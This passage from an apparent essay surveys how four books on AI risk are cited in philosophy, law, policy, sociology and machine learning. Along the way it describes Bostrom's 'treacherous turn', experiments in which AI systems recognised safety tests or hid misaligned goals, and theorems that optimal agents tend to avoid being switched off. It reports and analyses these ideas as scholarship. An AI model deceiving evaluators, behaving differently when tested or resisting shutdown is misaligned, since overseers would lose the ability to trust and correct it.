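$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

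In this model, the level of risk cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. A high risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for making risk reduction a global priority, although people who think the risk is high usually believe it does. When the risk is high, humanity will probably perish within the next few centuries even if it survives this one.

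Ord answers that the risk will not stay high. In his view, we live in an unusually dangerous period, the precipice of his title, and could reach safety beyond it. If the risk falls from one in six now to one in a thousand in each later century, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth $0.1 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1000$, or about 17 centuries, instead of a tenth of a century. Thorstad accepts that a large enough drop would rescue the argument, but doubts that we have good reason to expect one. The dispute therefore depends on a forecast about the distant future, for which there is very little evidence. Thorstad's citation is of one of the most informative kinds, because he took a problem from the book, generalized it into a model, and used it against the book's conclusion.

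### Attacks on the argument from superintelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. They say a machine would need general intelligence to surpass humans in every respect, and in humans this includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence is compatible with any goal. This requires intelligence to be purely instrumental, a skill at finding the means to a given end. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises, and that at least one premise is false if it stays the same.

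A defender of Bostrom can reply that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that by intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. A machine with far more of this skill than any human might outmanoeuvre us without questioning its goals, and one that did reflect on its goals might find no reason to change them. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise argues that critics who tie intelligence to moral reasoning misconstrue the orthogonality thesis. This seems a good answer to the charge that the argument is invalid. Whether planning skill can grow that far without other human abilities developing too is a separate question that philosophers can't settle by definition.

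Jehn and colleagues place Müller and Cannon under "arguments for optimism", with authors who would rather focus on dangers such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The label is a little misleading, since Müller and Cannon reject one argument that AI could do very significant damage but still think it could if badly designed or badly used.

John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters*, questions a different part of the book, Bostrom's warning of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. If this can happen, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety. Danaher compares this reasoning to sceptical theism in the philosophy of religion, which holds that suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding.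 Critics reply that this view undermines much of what we believe from experience. Danaher thinks Bostrom's reasoning could similarly undermine our trust in machines that have behaved well so far. He leaves open whether this is a reason to reject the argument or a further reason to worry.

Danaher and Müller and Cannon disagree with Bostrom, but no one could write papers like these without working through his argument.

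Cremer and Kemp criticize the definitions, philosophy and methods of the field that Bostrom and Ord helped to build. They call its dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach. They object that defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential depends on an idea of what humanity should become, and that a small group of scholars with unusual views has supplied that idea. As Jehn and colleagues summarize the paper, Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of relying on technological fixes chosen by experts, and call for more diverse researchers and more democratic policy recommendations.

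*The Precipice* already contains part of an answer. Ord understands humanity's potential broadly, as the futures that remain open to it, and he gives several reasons to protect it, including duties to people alive now and to past generations. Work by Seth Baum, one of the field's two most prolific authors, supports another reply. According to Jehn and colleagues, he concludes that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophe, and that only some depend on the very long term. If he is right, people who reject the techno-utopian vision can still support most of the field's practical proposals. They would still have to decide who chooses among those proposals, which is the part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism that a better definition can't answer.

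## How do law, policy and social science use the books?

Lawyers and officials help choose among proposals to reduce catastrophic risk, and social scientists study the people who make those proposals. These groups have different reasons to cite the four books. A legal scholar often needs an authority for a statement, an official needs to know which dangers to prepare for, and a sociologist may care more about who reads Bostrom than about whether he is right.

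AI ethics has at least rough counts by author, but a brief web search in October 2026 found no count of law review articles that cite any of the four books. The evidence for law, policy and social science consists of examples, which can show how people use the books but not how often.

### Legal scholarship

Legal articles contain many citations because law reviews expect a footnote for almost every claim. Footnotes in American legal writing also use signals, which most other fields omit, to show how a source relates to a statement. "See" introduces a source that supports the statement, "but see" one that contradicts it, "cf." one that makes a different but comparable point, and "see generally" background reading. A reader can often guess from the signal how much the author relies on the source.

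Both of the weaker signals appear in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter by Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore. He asks whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company does. He answers that most legal systems could do this but none has to, and that for now none should. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing.

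Superintelligence comes up mainly in the second half of the chapter. Where Chesterman defines the term, he cites page 22 of *Superintelligence* in a footnote, with "Cf". Soon afterwards he mentions Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity in pursuing it. The footnote there begins "See generally" and cites Russell's *Human Compatible* and a chapter on existentialism, so a citation index would link the example to Russell's book even though Chesterman attributes it to Bostrom. For the control problem, he cites a 2003 chapter by Bostrom. The two books give him a definition and some background, but his advice against legal personhood for present systems does not depend on either.

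Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*, but neither *Superintelligence* nor *The Precipice*. They survey research on designing AI systems to act in accordance with the law and describe three ways to use law for this. Developers could make a system obey legal rules, so that it refuses, for instance, to write a fraudulent advertisement. They could teach it methods that judges use to interpret unclear rules. Or they could copy legal structures, such as the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf.

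Kolt and Caputo's team cite Russell and Christian together twice in the first two sections of the survey, both times for the general aim of aligning AI with human interests or values. Both are passing mentions, and none of the three proposals depends on them.

Kolt and colleagues could have made more use of Russell's argument. Agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification before acting, and Russell similarly argues that a robot unsure what its owner wants has a reason to leave the decision to her. But when Kolt and colleagues discuss the agent's duty, they cite a standard summary of agency law and recent papers on AI agents, not Russell's book. Lawyers naturally draw on centuries of cases about employees and trustees, so a similar idea can appear in a legal paper without a citation to the book.

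The survey is also hard to assign to one field. Its lead authors work in law and AI governance, and the other fifteen include computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers. They had it reviewed on OpenReview, which many machine learning conferences and journals use. A database that labels papers by where they appear could easily count its citations to Russell and Christian as computer science.

Noam Kolt, one of the two lead authors, also wrote *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), an article due to appear in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He argues that AI agents will come to play three kinds of role in the legal system: doing things that the law forbids or requires, using contracts and courts, and helping to write and enforce the law. The article has more than 120 footnotes and cites none of the four books, although several of its points are close to theirs.

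| Point in Kolt's article | Closest argument in the four books | Source that Kolt cites |
|---|---|---|
| Until recently, machines beyond human ability belonged to futurism and science fiction | Bostrom's account of superintelligence | Books and papers by Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, from 1988 to 2005 |
| People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are | Bostrom's control problem | His own earlier article on governing AI agents |
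| An AI told to make the maximum legal profit will find loopholes nobody foresaw | Russell's criticism of fixed objectives | Bruce Schneier, a computer security researcher |
| AI agents behave differently when they know that someone is testing them | Bostrom's treacherous turn | A 2025 experiment on language models |

Kolt almost certainly knows this literature, since he cited *Human Compatible* in the survey. The last row of the table suggests one reason for the omission. In 2014, Bostrom could only argue that a machine might behave well while people were watching. A lawyer making a similar claim today can cite an experiment, which is better evidence than a philosopher's thought experiment.

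A citation count for *Human Compatible* would also miss some of Russell's influence. Kolt cites the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig for its definition of an agent. Kolt also cites a 2024 article in *Science* on regulating advanced AI agents, which Russell and Kolt wrote with three others.

Searching for the word "superintelligence" would not help either. The works by Chesterman, by Kolt, and by Kolt and Caputo's team all use it, but only Chesterman's cites the book of that name.

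Some legal arguments depend on ideas like those in the books much more than these footnotes suggest. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the claim that human-level AI systems will by default pursue goals that people don't want. They expect this mismatch to put people and machines into strategic competition, which could lead to catastrophic violence. Kolt summarises their remedy as giving AI systems private-law rights, so that both sides have more to gain from dealing with each other. He objects that this could backfire. Companies also gained power when the law recognised them, and some have used it to shape the law in their own interest.

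The safety case for such rights relies on a premise close to Bostrom's and Russell's, that capable machines are likely to have goals that conflict with ours. If AI systems had no goals that people would object to, the case would be much weaker. Salib and Goldstein credit "leading AI researchers" with the idea that violent conflict is possible, which shows that legal scholars can take this reasoning from scientists as well as from books.

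Other lawyers write about dangerous AI without assuming superintelligence or a theory of what machines will want. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), for example, considers AI agents that are as good as human experts at computer tasks. People already use computers to commit crimes, so such an agent could do things that would be illegal if a person did them. If many lawyers approach dangerous AI this way, law could have a low citing rate for the four books even though lawyers take the danger seriously.

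These five works are a small and unrepresentative sample. Kolt and Cullen O'Keefe each worked on two of them, and all five are about advanced AI, where citations to the books should be easiest to find. The books are probably cited less often across all legal writing on AI, much of which deals with privacy, copyright or liability for ordinary software.

### Policy documents

In government documents, it is even more important to distinguish a citation from a mention of an author or a borrowed phrase. Speeches and statutes normally have no reference lists, so a citation index would not record a book their writers used.

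In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2021, Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old who has become old enough to get into serious trouble. He credited the "Oxford philosopher Toby Ord", who makes the comparison in *The Precipice*. The speech is good evidence that Ord's ideas had reached the prime minister or his speechwriters, but it does not add to the book's citation count.

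Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence that policymakers use the books. Jehn and colleagues judge that policymakers have made only limited use of existential-risk research, but they point to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and the UN's Pact for the Future as signs of progress. The Act, which Congress passed in 2022, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than Ord's definition because Congress left out its most philosophical part, humanity's long-term potential.

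The Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, warns of "catastrophic and existential risks". Diplomats could have taken that language from elsewhere, since small island states have long called climate change an existential threat. The phrase alone doesn't show that any of the Pact's drafters had read Ord or Bostrom.

A researcher could, in principle, properly count how often policy documents cite the books. Overton, a database of policy documents, records which scholarly works they cite, and long expert assessments such as the International AI Safety Report have reference lists much like those of academic papers. But Overton covers think tanks as well as governments and international bodies, and the researcher would have to separate them, because five citations from finance ministries would be much better evidence of the reach of *Superintelligence* than fifty from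 institutes that specialise in AI risk.

### What a policy scholar made of *Superintelligence*

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in *Futures*, is an early and unusually detailed reading from policy studies. Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI, wrote it at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes, with funding from a programme on responsible innovation, the study of how to bring public values into technology early.

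Brundage accepted the book's central claim and thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that the risks of future AI need no attention today. Many newspaper critics had replied that existing AI was too limited to be dangerous. Brundage thought they had missed the point, because even if highly intelligent machines were decades away, making them safe could be difficult enough to justify starting research at once.

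He also accepted the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He wrote that an agent could, without contradiction, be as intelligent as Einstein and have counting blades of grass as its final goal. Together, the two claims persuaded him that designers would have to choose a superintelligent machine's goals very carefully, because it would do what they asked for even if they wished they had asked for something else. He repeated an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

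His main doubts concerned speed. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one project could pull so far ahead of all others that it could impose its goals on the world. He described the growth of a machine's intelligence $I$ as the effort that goes into improving it, $O$, divided by the difficulty of improving it, $R$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

$O$ may rise slowly while people do the improving. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the machine does most of the improving itself. If its effort is then proportional to its intelligence, so that $O = cI$, and $R$ stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every $(R\ln 2)/c$ units of time.

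Brundage reported three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many different mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it, and a single project is unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online discussion of the book, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology leads to much faster progress, so doubling $O$ might not double the rate of improvement.

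Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, raised the third objection, that AI might run into a wall of rapidly growing complexity. In Bostrom's formula, this means $R$ rises with $I$. If the two rise in proportion, intelligence grows at a steady pace with no explosion, and if $R$ rises faster than $I$, growth slows.

Brundage claimed only that the book hadn't settled the matter, not that these objections refuted Bostrom. The list is also dated, because Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn about the danger. Kolt cites a 2025 paper with Bengio as first author, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

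Brundage was least satisfied with the chapters on what society should do. Bostrom proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but noted that Bostrom says little about which technologies belong in which group or how a government could change their pace. Bostrom also recommends collaboration between AI projects, but does not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. Bostrom wants superintelligence developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and Brundage pointed out that researchers had long called for bringing values into the design of technology. He added that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

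His criticism may help explain why officials would use the vocabulary of existential risk more readily than they would use the books themselves, since a minister who accepted every argument in *Superintelligence* would still not know what to put in a bill.

### Social scientists and the people who read the books

Social scientists can also cite a book as evidence about its readers. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the field is founded on ideas from existential-risk research, effective altruism (trying to find the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Recruitment and research reinforce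 each other, and members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

Studies of this kind don't fit neatly into the five uses of a citation. A sociologist who cites *The Precipice* because newcomers to AI safety read it doesn't need a view on whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate is right. The sociologist is using the book as evidence about the community, much as a historian of religion might cite a sermon. The citation still adds to Ord's count in the social sciences, and that count will rise if sociologists become more interested in AI safety, even if none of them is persuaded.

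Hostile work has the same effect. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that much of the ambition to build human-level AI comes from a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Such critics have to address Bostrom's writing because they think its influence is harmful.

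A library listing is even less informative. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an online catalogue, with a summary that reads like publisher's copy and praises the book as a "reconceptualization of the essential task of our time". The listing shows that a cataloguer thought the book relevant to social scientists, but not that any of them used it.

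The main criticism in this literature is that the AI safety community checks its claims mostly against its own convictions. People who already share a moral outlook write the forum posts, judge the prizes and advise the next recruits, so their agreement may reflect who joined more than the risk itself. This worry is more credible because existential-risk research, an overlapping field, has a narrow membership. Jehn and colleagues report that about three quarters of its authors are men and around 60% of its publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom.

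Defenders can answer that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is sound. If instrumental convergence is wrong, someone should be able to identify the faulty step, regardless of who first proposed it or funded the research. They can also point to Bengio, who was already eminent and openly sceptical in 2015 and later came to share much of the concern. Some of the evidence now comes from tests of real systems. Kolt and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems recognised safety tests or concealed that their goals differed from what their developers intended.

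This is a good reply to anyone who treats the history of the idea as a refutation. It is less effective against Ahmed and her colleagues, who want to help outsiders evaluate the community's claims, which doesn't require showing that the claims are false. People from the same community also ran some of those experiments, so outsiders still have reason to ask for independent replication.

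## How often do technical machine learning papers cite the books?

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method, tests it against older methods and reports which did better. Its authors have no need to mention human extinction, so most papers at technical machine learning venues would probably cite none of the four books even if every author had read them all. Papers whose subject gives their authors a reason to mention the books are more useful to examine.

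### Papers with an occasion to cite the books

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences were general, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, five were about language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check whether each match belonged to either field.

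This left 6,442 papers. Those that matched only safety keywords counted as purely safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords as purely ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609). The share with at least some safety content is therefore

$$\frac{2874+609}{102329}\approx 3.4\%.$$

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own group. They didn't count citations to the books, but the 3.4% figure is a rough guide to the share of papers that had an obvious reason to cite one, since a paper about machines that resist shutdown is on Bostrom's subject, unlike one about image compression.

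Papers outside the 3.4% can still cite the books, so that figure is not a strict limit. A paper on game-playing programs may mention *Human Compatible* in its first paragraph, and a paper on biased risk scores may well cite Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. If we add the ethics papers, the share with reason to cite Christian's book rises to 6.3%. The corpus also leaves out journals, preprints, and the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML.

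Many papers in the 3.4% have little reason to cite the books. Roytburg and Miller took some of their safety keywords from surveys that cover robustness, so a paper on a classifier that fails in snow could count as safety research.

The three specialised conferences also raise the figure. They published only 1,603 of the papers, but probably a large part of the safety and ethics work. Safety and mixed papers make up between 1.9% and 3.5% of the papers at the other nine conferences. The lower figure assumes that all 1,603 are among the 3,483 safety and mixed papers, and the higher assumes that none are.

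If one in ten of the safety and mixed papers cited *Superintelligence*, a respectable rate for a philosopher's book in a technical literature, that would be only about 350 papers in more than five years. Google Scholar had already found about seven times as many citations by 2021. The citing rate across the whole corpus would be about 3 per 1,000 papers.

Nobody seems to have published the share of technical machine learning papers that cite the books, though it wouldn't be hard to estimate. If the rate were about 10%, a researcher could estimate it to within three or four percentage points by checking the reference lists of 300 randomly chosen papers.

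### Four reference lists

The four papers below are among the most influential in technical AI safety. They can at least show what a citation to one of the books looks like in this literature.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what the person values. Russell, one of the four authors, published his book three years later. The paper cites *Superintelligence* once, early in the introduction, for the claim that giving machines the right values has long-term implications for humanity. The same sentence also mentions short-term uses, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants.

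In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five problems for experimental research. They illustrate them with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or switch off its cameras so that it no longer sees any mess. They cite *Superintelligence* three times, each time setting it apart from their own work. The first citation is for concerns about the longer-term effects of powerful AI. The second is for "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents, which they say "one need not invoke" to discuss accidents productively. They add that such scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation, and cite critics including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Bostrom's book. The third comes near the end, where they place Bostrom in a "futurist community" whose work has had little to do with modern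 machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller, however, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and say *Concrete Problems* turned their worries into a technical agenda. Amodei and colleagues present the five problems mainly as extensions of existing machine learning research. But in their acknowledgements they thank Toby Ord for discussions and comments, four years before he published *The Precipice*, which gives some support to Roytburg and Miller's account.

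Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train a system when nobody can write down what it should do. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward $\hat r$, so that

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1}+e^{\sum \hat r_2}}.$$

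If the rewards add up to 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the network predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the first. The system then trains to maximize this predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way with about an hour of a person's time. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots.

Christiano and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* once, alongside *Concrete Problems* and a magazine article by Russell, when they mention recent concerns that the objectives of AI systems might not match our values. They hope their method will help address those concerns, so the citation explains part of their motive. It is still a passing mention, because the method doesn't depend on the book.

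The fourth paper depends more on the books. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) open *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power. They credit the hypothesis to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, and spend the rest of the paper developing a mathematical version of it.

| Paper | Venue | Year | Books cited | Use |
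|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | NeurIPS | 2016 | *Superintelligence* | Passing mention |
| Amodei and colleagues | Preprint | 2016 | *Superintelligence* | Two passing mentions, one mild criticism |
| Christiano and colleagues | NeurIPS | 2017 | *Superintelligence* | Passing mention, as part of the motive |
| Turner and colleagues | NeurIPS | 2021, after a 2019 preprint | *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* | Source of a problem |

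These four papers were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of papers in the field cite the books. All four are about machines with the wrong objectives, so it is unsurprising that each cites at least one of the books. They also aren't independent, since Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on both the second and the third. The first three appeared before Russell's, Ord's and Christian's books and could not have cited them. All four appeared before ChatGPT, so they don't show how often the much larger recent literature cites the books.

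The four papers do show that a paper can share a book's concerns but make little use of the book. Judging by their citations, three of them don't depend on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for their methods or results.

### Research agendas that avoided extinction

*Concrete Problems* was not unusual in saying little about catastrophe. In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) write that existential risk from AI was not "explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" they knew of. They review five earlier agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, including *Concrete Problems* and *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

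They suggest four reasons. First, existential safety concerns so many people, alive now and in the future, that it is a hard objective for one researcher to pursue. Second, computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do. Third, most research that could help prevent a catastrophe also helps with smaller problems, and authors prefer to explain their work with a concrete example. Fourth, the public first encountered the idea in science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

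The third reason fits *Concrete Problems* well. *Concrete Problems* makes its point with a cleaning robot and a vase, so it doesn't need to cite a book about the end of humanity. The same reason also suggests that Ord's book is the least likely of the four to be cited in technical papers, because these agendas had little use for a definition of existential catastrophe or an estimate of its probability.

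Critch and Krueger examine 29 directions for technical research and consider how each might reduce the risk of human extinction and what harm it might cause as a side effect. They also argue that AI could threaten humanity without reaching human-level or general intelligence, so their case doesn't depend on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. They cite a 1998 article by Bostrom when they introduce that term, and a 2013 article of his for routes to extinction.

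In the preface, two researchers describe the agendas they knew. They qualify their claim with "explicitly" and "at length", so it is consistent with brief mentions of Bostrom, such as those in *Concrete Problems*.

### How power-seeking became a theorem

Critch also co-wrote Turner and colleagues' paper on the part of the instrumental convergence thesis that concerns power. Critics, including the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, had objected that people who expect machines to want power are projecting a human trait onto them. Turner and colleagues wanted to settle whether machines could tend to seek power without human-like drives.

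Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The model has a set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward function $R$ that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They fix the states and actions and ask what optimal policies do for most reward functions.

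They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$. Then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

$E_R$ is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its starting state, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

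Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is that state's average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

These numbers depend on how we spread probability over the reward functions. If we were sure that the agent would get reward only for being switched off, the switched-off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare reward functions by moving the same rewards between states.

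In a simplified example, an agent can end up in one of three states, "off", "library" or "garden", and cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 5, 2 and 1 to these states. In two of them, "off" gets the 5, and the optimal policy is to be switched off. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on. The same holds for any three different rewards. With 1,000 other states instead of two, staying on would be optimal in 1,000 out of every 1,001 assignments.

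Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A single "off" state is a very small set, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises average reward will avoid being switched off. They also prove that a similar result about keeping options open holds for every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

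"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates its theorem with the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the rules of the game but replace the score with some other reward function, it is usually still best not to walk straight into a ghost, because a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes.

This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, because nothing in the model resembles ambition or fear of death. It is much weaker as a forecast about real machines.

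The theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we split "off" into two states, one with a lamp lit and one without, and let the agent choose between them. Then "off" and "on" have two outcomes each, and staying on no longer has an advantage.

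An agent may also gain power in this sense, by keeping its options open, without limiting ours. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower others. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone else.

Finally, the theorem covers only optimal policies in a finite world, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up, removes much of this restriction by extending the result to a wide range of decision procedures that we can redirect from one outcome to another by changing their settings. In the three-state example, an agent that sometimes makes mistakes but is more likely to choose outcomes with higher rewards would still lean towards staying on in at least four of the six assignments.

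The theorem's link to real systems remains an assumption. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the same extension, predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. A neural network may instead have learned habits that earned reward in training without aiming at reward, and we can't use the theorem to determine which of these we have built.

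Even Turner and colleagues credit other sources alongside the two books. They cite Omohundro, quote Bostrom's 2012 article for an exact statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, and attribute the example of a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, by way of Russell's textbook. They took a question worth answering from the books, but their proofs don't depend on Bostrom or Russell being right about anything.

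### Influential papers on value alignment

Technical work on alignment has since grown into a large literature with its own standard references. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) starts from four "seed" papers, each with more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations. One is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The other three, from 2021 and 2022, describe how OpenAI and Anthropic trained language models to follow instructions and to be helpful and harmless.

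They then found 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds. They ranked these by citations, dropped those that used the term only in passing, and read 94 closely. Two of the researchers annotated each paper using a list of questions about how it treats human values.

| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Doesn't say which people's values the system should follow | 91% |
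| Uses some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% |

The percentages are imprecise because annotators sometimes disagreed about how to classify papers. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the figures in their table average only 70%. Annotators agreed about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defines values. Most of the percentages are so high that the broad pattern would probably hold if some papers were reclassified.

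Smart and colleagues don't report how many of the 94 papers cite any of the four books, but their results suggest why the number might be low. An author would naturally cite Russell or Christian when explaining what human values are or whose values a machine should serve, and most of the papers address neither question. They describe training a model on a set of recorded preferences and measuring the result.

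The choice of seeds supports the same conclusion. A newcomer who wants a reference for the idea that machines should learn what people want can cite Christiano and colleagues, who also provide a working method, while a book can offer only the idea. Some papers in the sample still address the books' subject by presenting alignment as a way to avert catastrophe, but Smart and colleagues describe these as a subset.

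The choice of starting papers biases these results. All four are about training from feedback, so they lead mostly to other papers on that subject. Because that method works by maximising a reward, a high figure for utility maximisation was almost guaranteed. Starting from the paper by Turner and colleagues would have turned up more theory, and perhaps more citations to Bostrom.

### Does it help to be a computer scientist?

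There is very little evidence on whether machine learning researchers prefer to cite Russell, who is one of their own, over the philosopher Bostrom, and the three papers that bear on it are evenly split. Of the four papers in the first table, only the one by Turner and colleagues came out after *Human Compatible*, and it cites both men's books in the same sentence. Roytburg and Miller, who work in machine learning and computer science departments, cite *Superintelligence* and none of the other three books, though they do cite a 2025 article on regulation that Russell helped to write. Smart and colleagues cite *Human Compatible*, once for the belief that aligning AI with human values could avert a catastrophe.

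Technical machine learning papers cite Russell's research more than his book on AI risk. Christiano and colleagues cite three works that Russell wrote or co-wrote, two of them technical papers, and one work by Bostrom. Neither Christiano nor his colleagues co-wrote those two papers, so these aren't self-citations.

Researchers may cite Stuart Russell's technical papers instead of his book, *Human Compatible*. The book's central proposal already appears in his paper with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in a form that other researchers can build on.

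An example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows what the technical version adds. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and only she knows $\theta$. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she likes staples slightly more. If she does what is best for her in the first round alone, she makes two staples. A robot that started by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely now concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, guesses 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as a sign that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

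A person can therefore do better by acting in a way that isn't optimal by itself, because the robot learns more from it. Earlier methods assumed that people always act as well as they can on the task in front of them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this assumption generally leads to worse results. A machine learning researcher who uses or improves on that result has to cite the paper but doesn't have to cite the book.

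Bostrom has no technical papers of this kind that researchers could cite instead of *Superintelligence*, although his 2012 article serves some of the same purposes. The book also had five years to become the standard reference before Russell's came out. So if a proper count showed that machine learning papers cite *Superintelligence* more often than *Human Compatible*, we couldn't conclude that Bostrom influenced them more. A fairer comparison would use only papers written since 2020, leave out those by Russell's co-authors and former students, and count citations of his technical papers on the same ideas together with citations of his book.

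## Does a low count in machine learning mean the arguments did not arrive?

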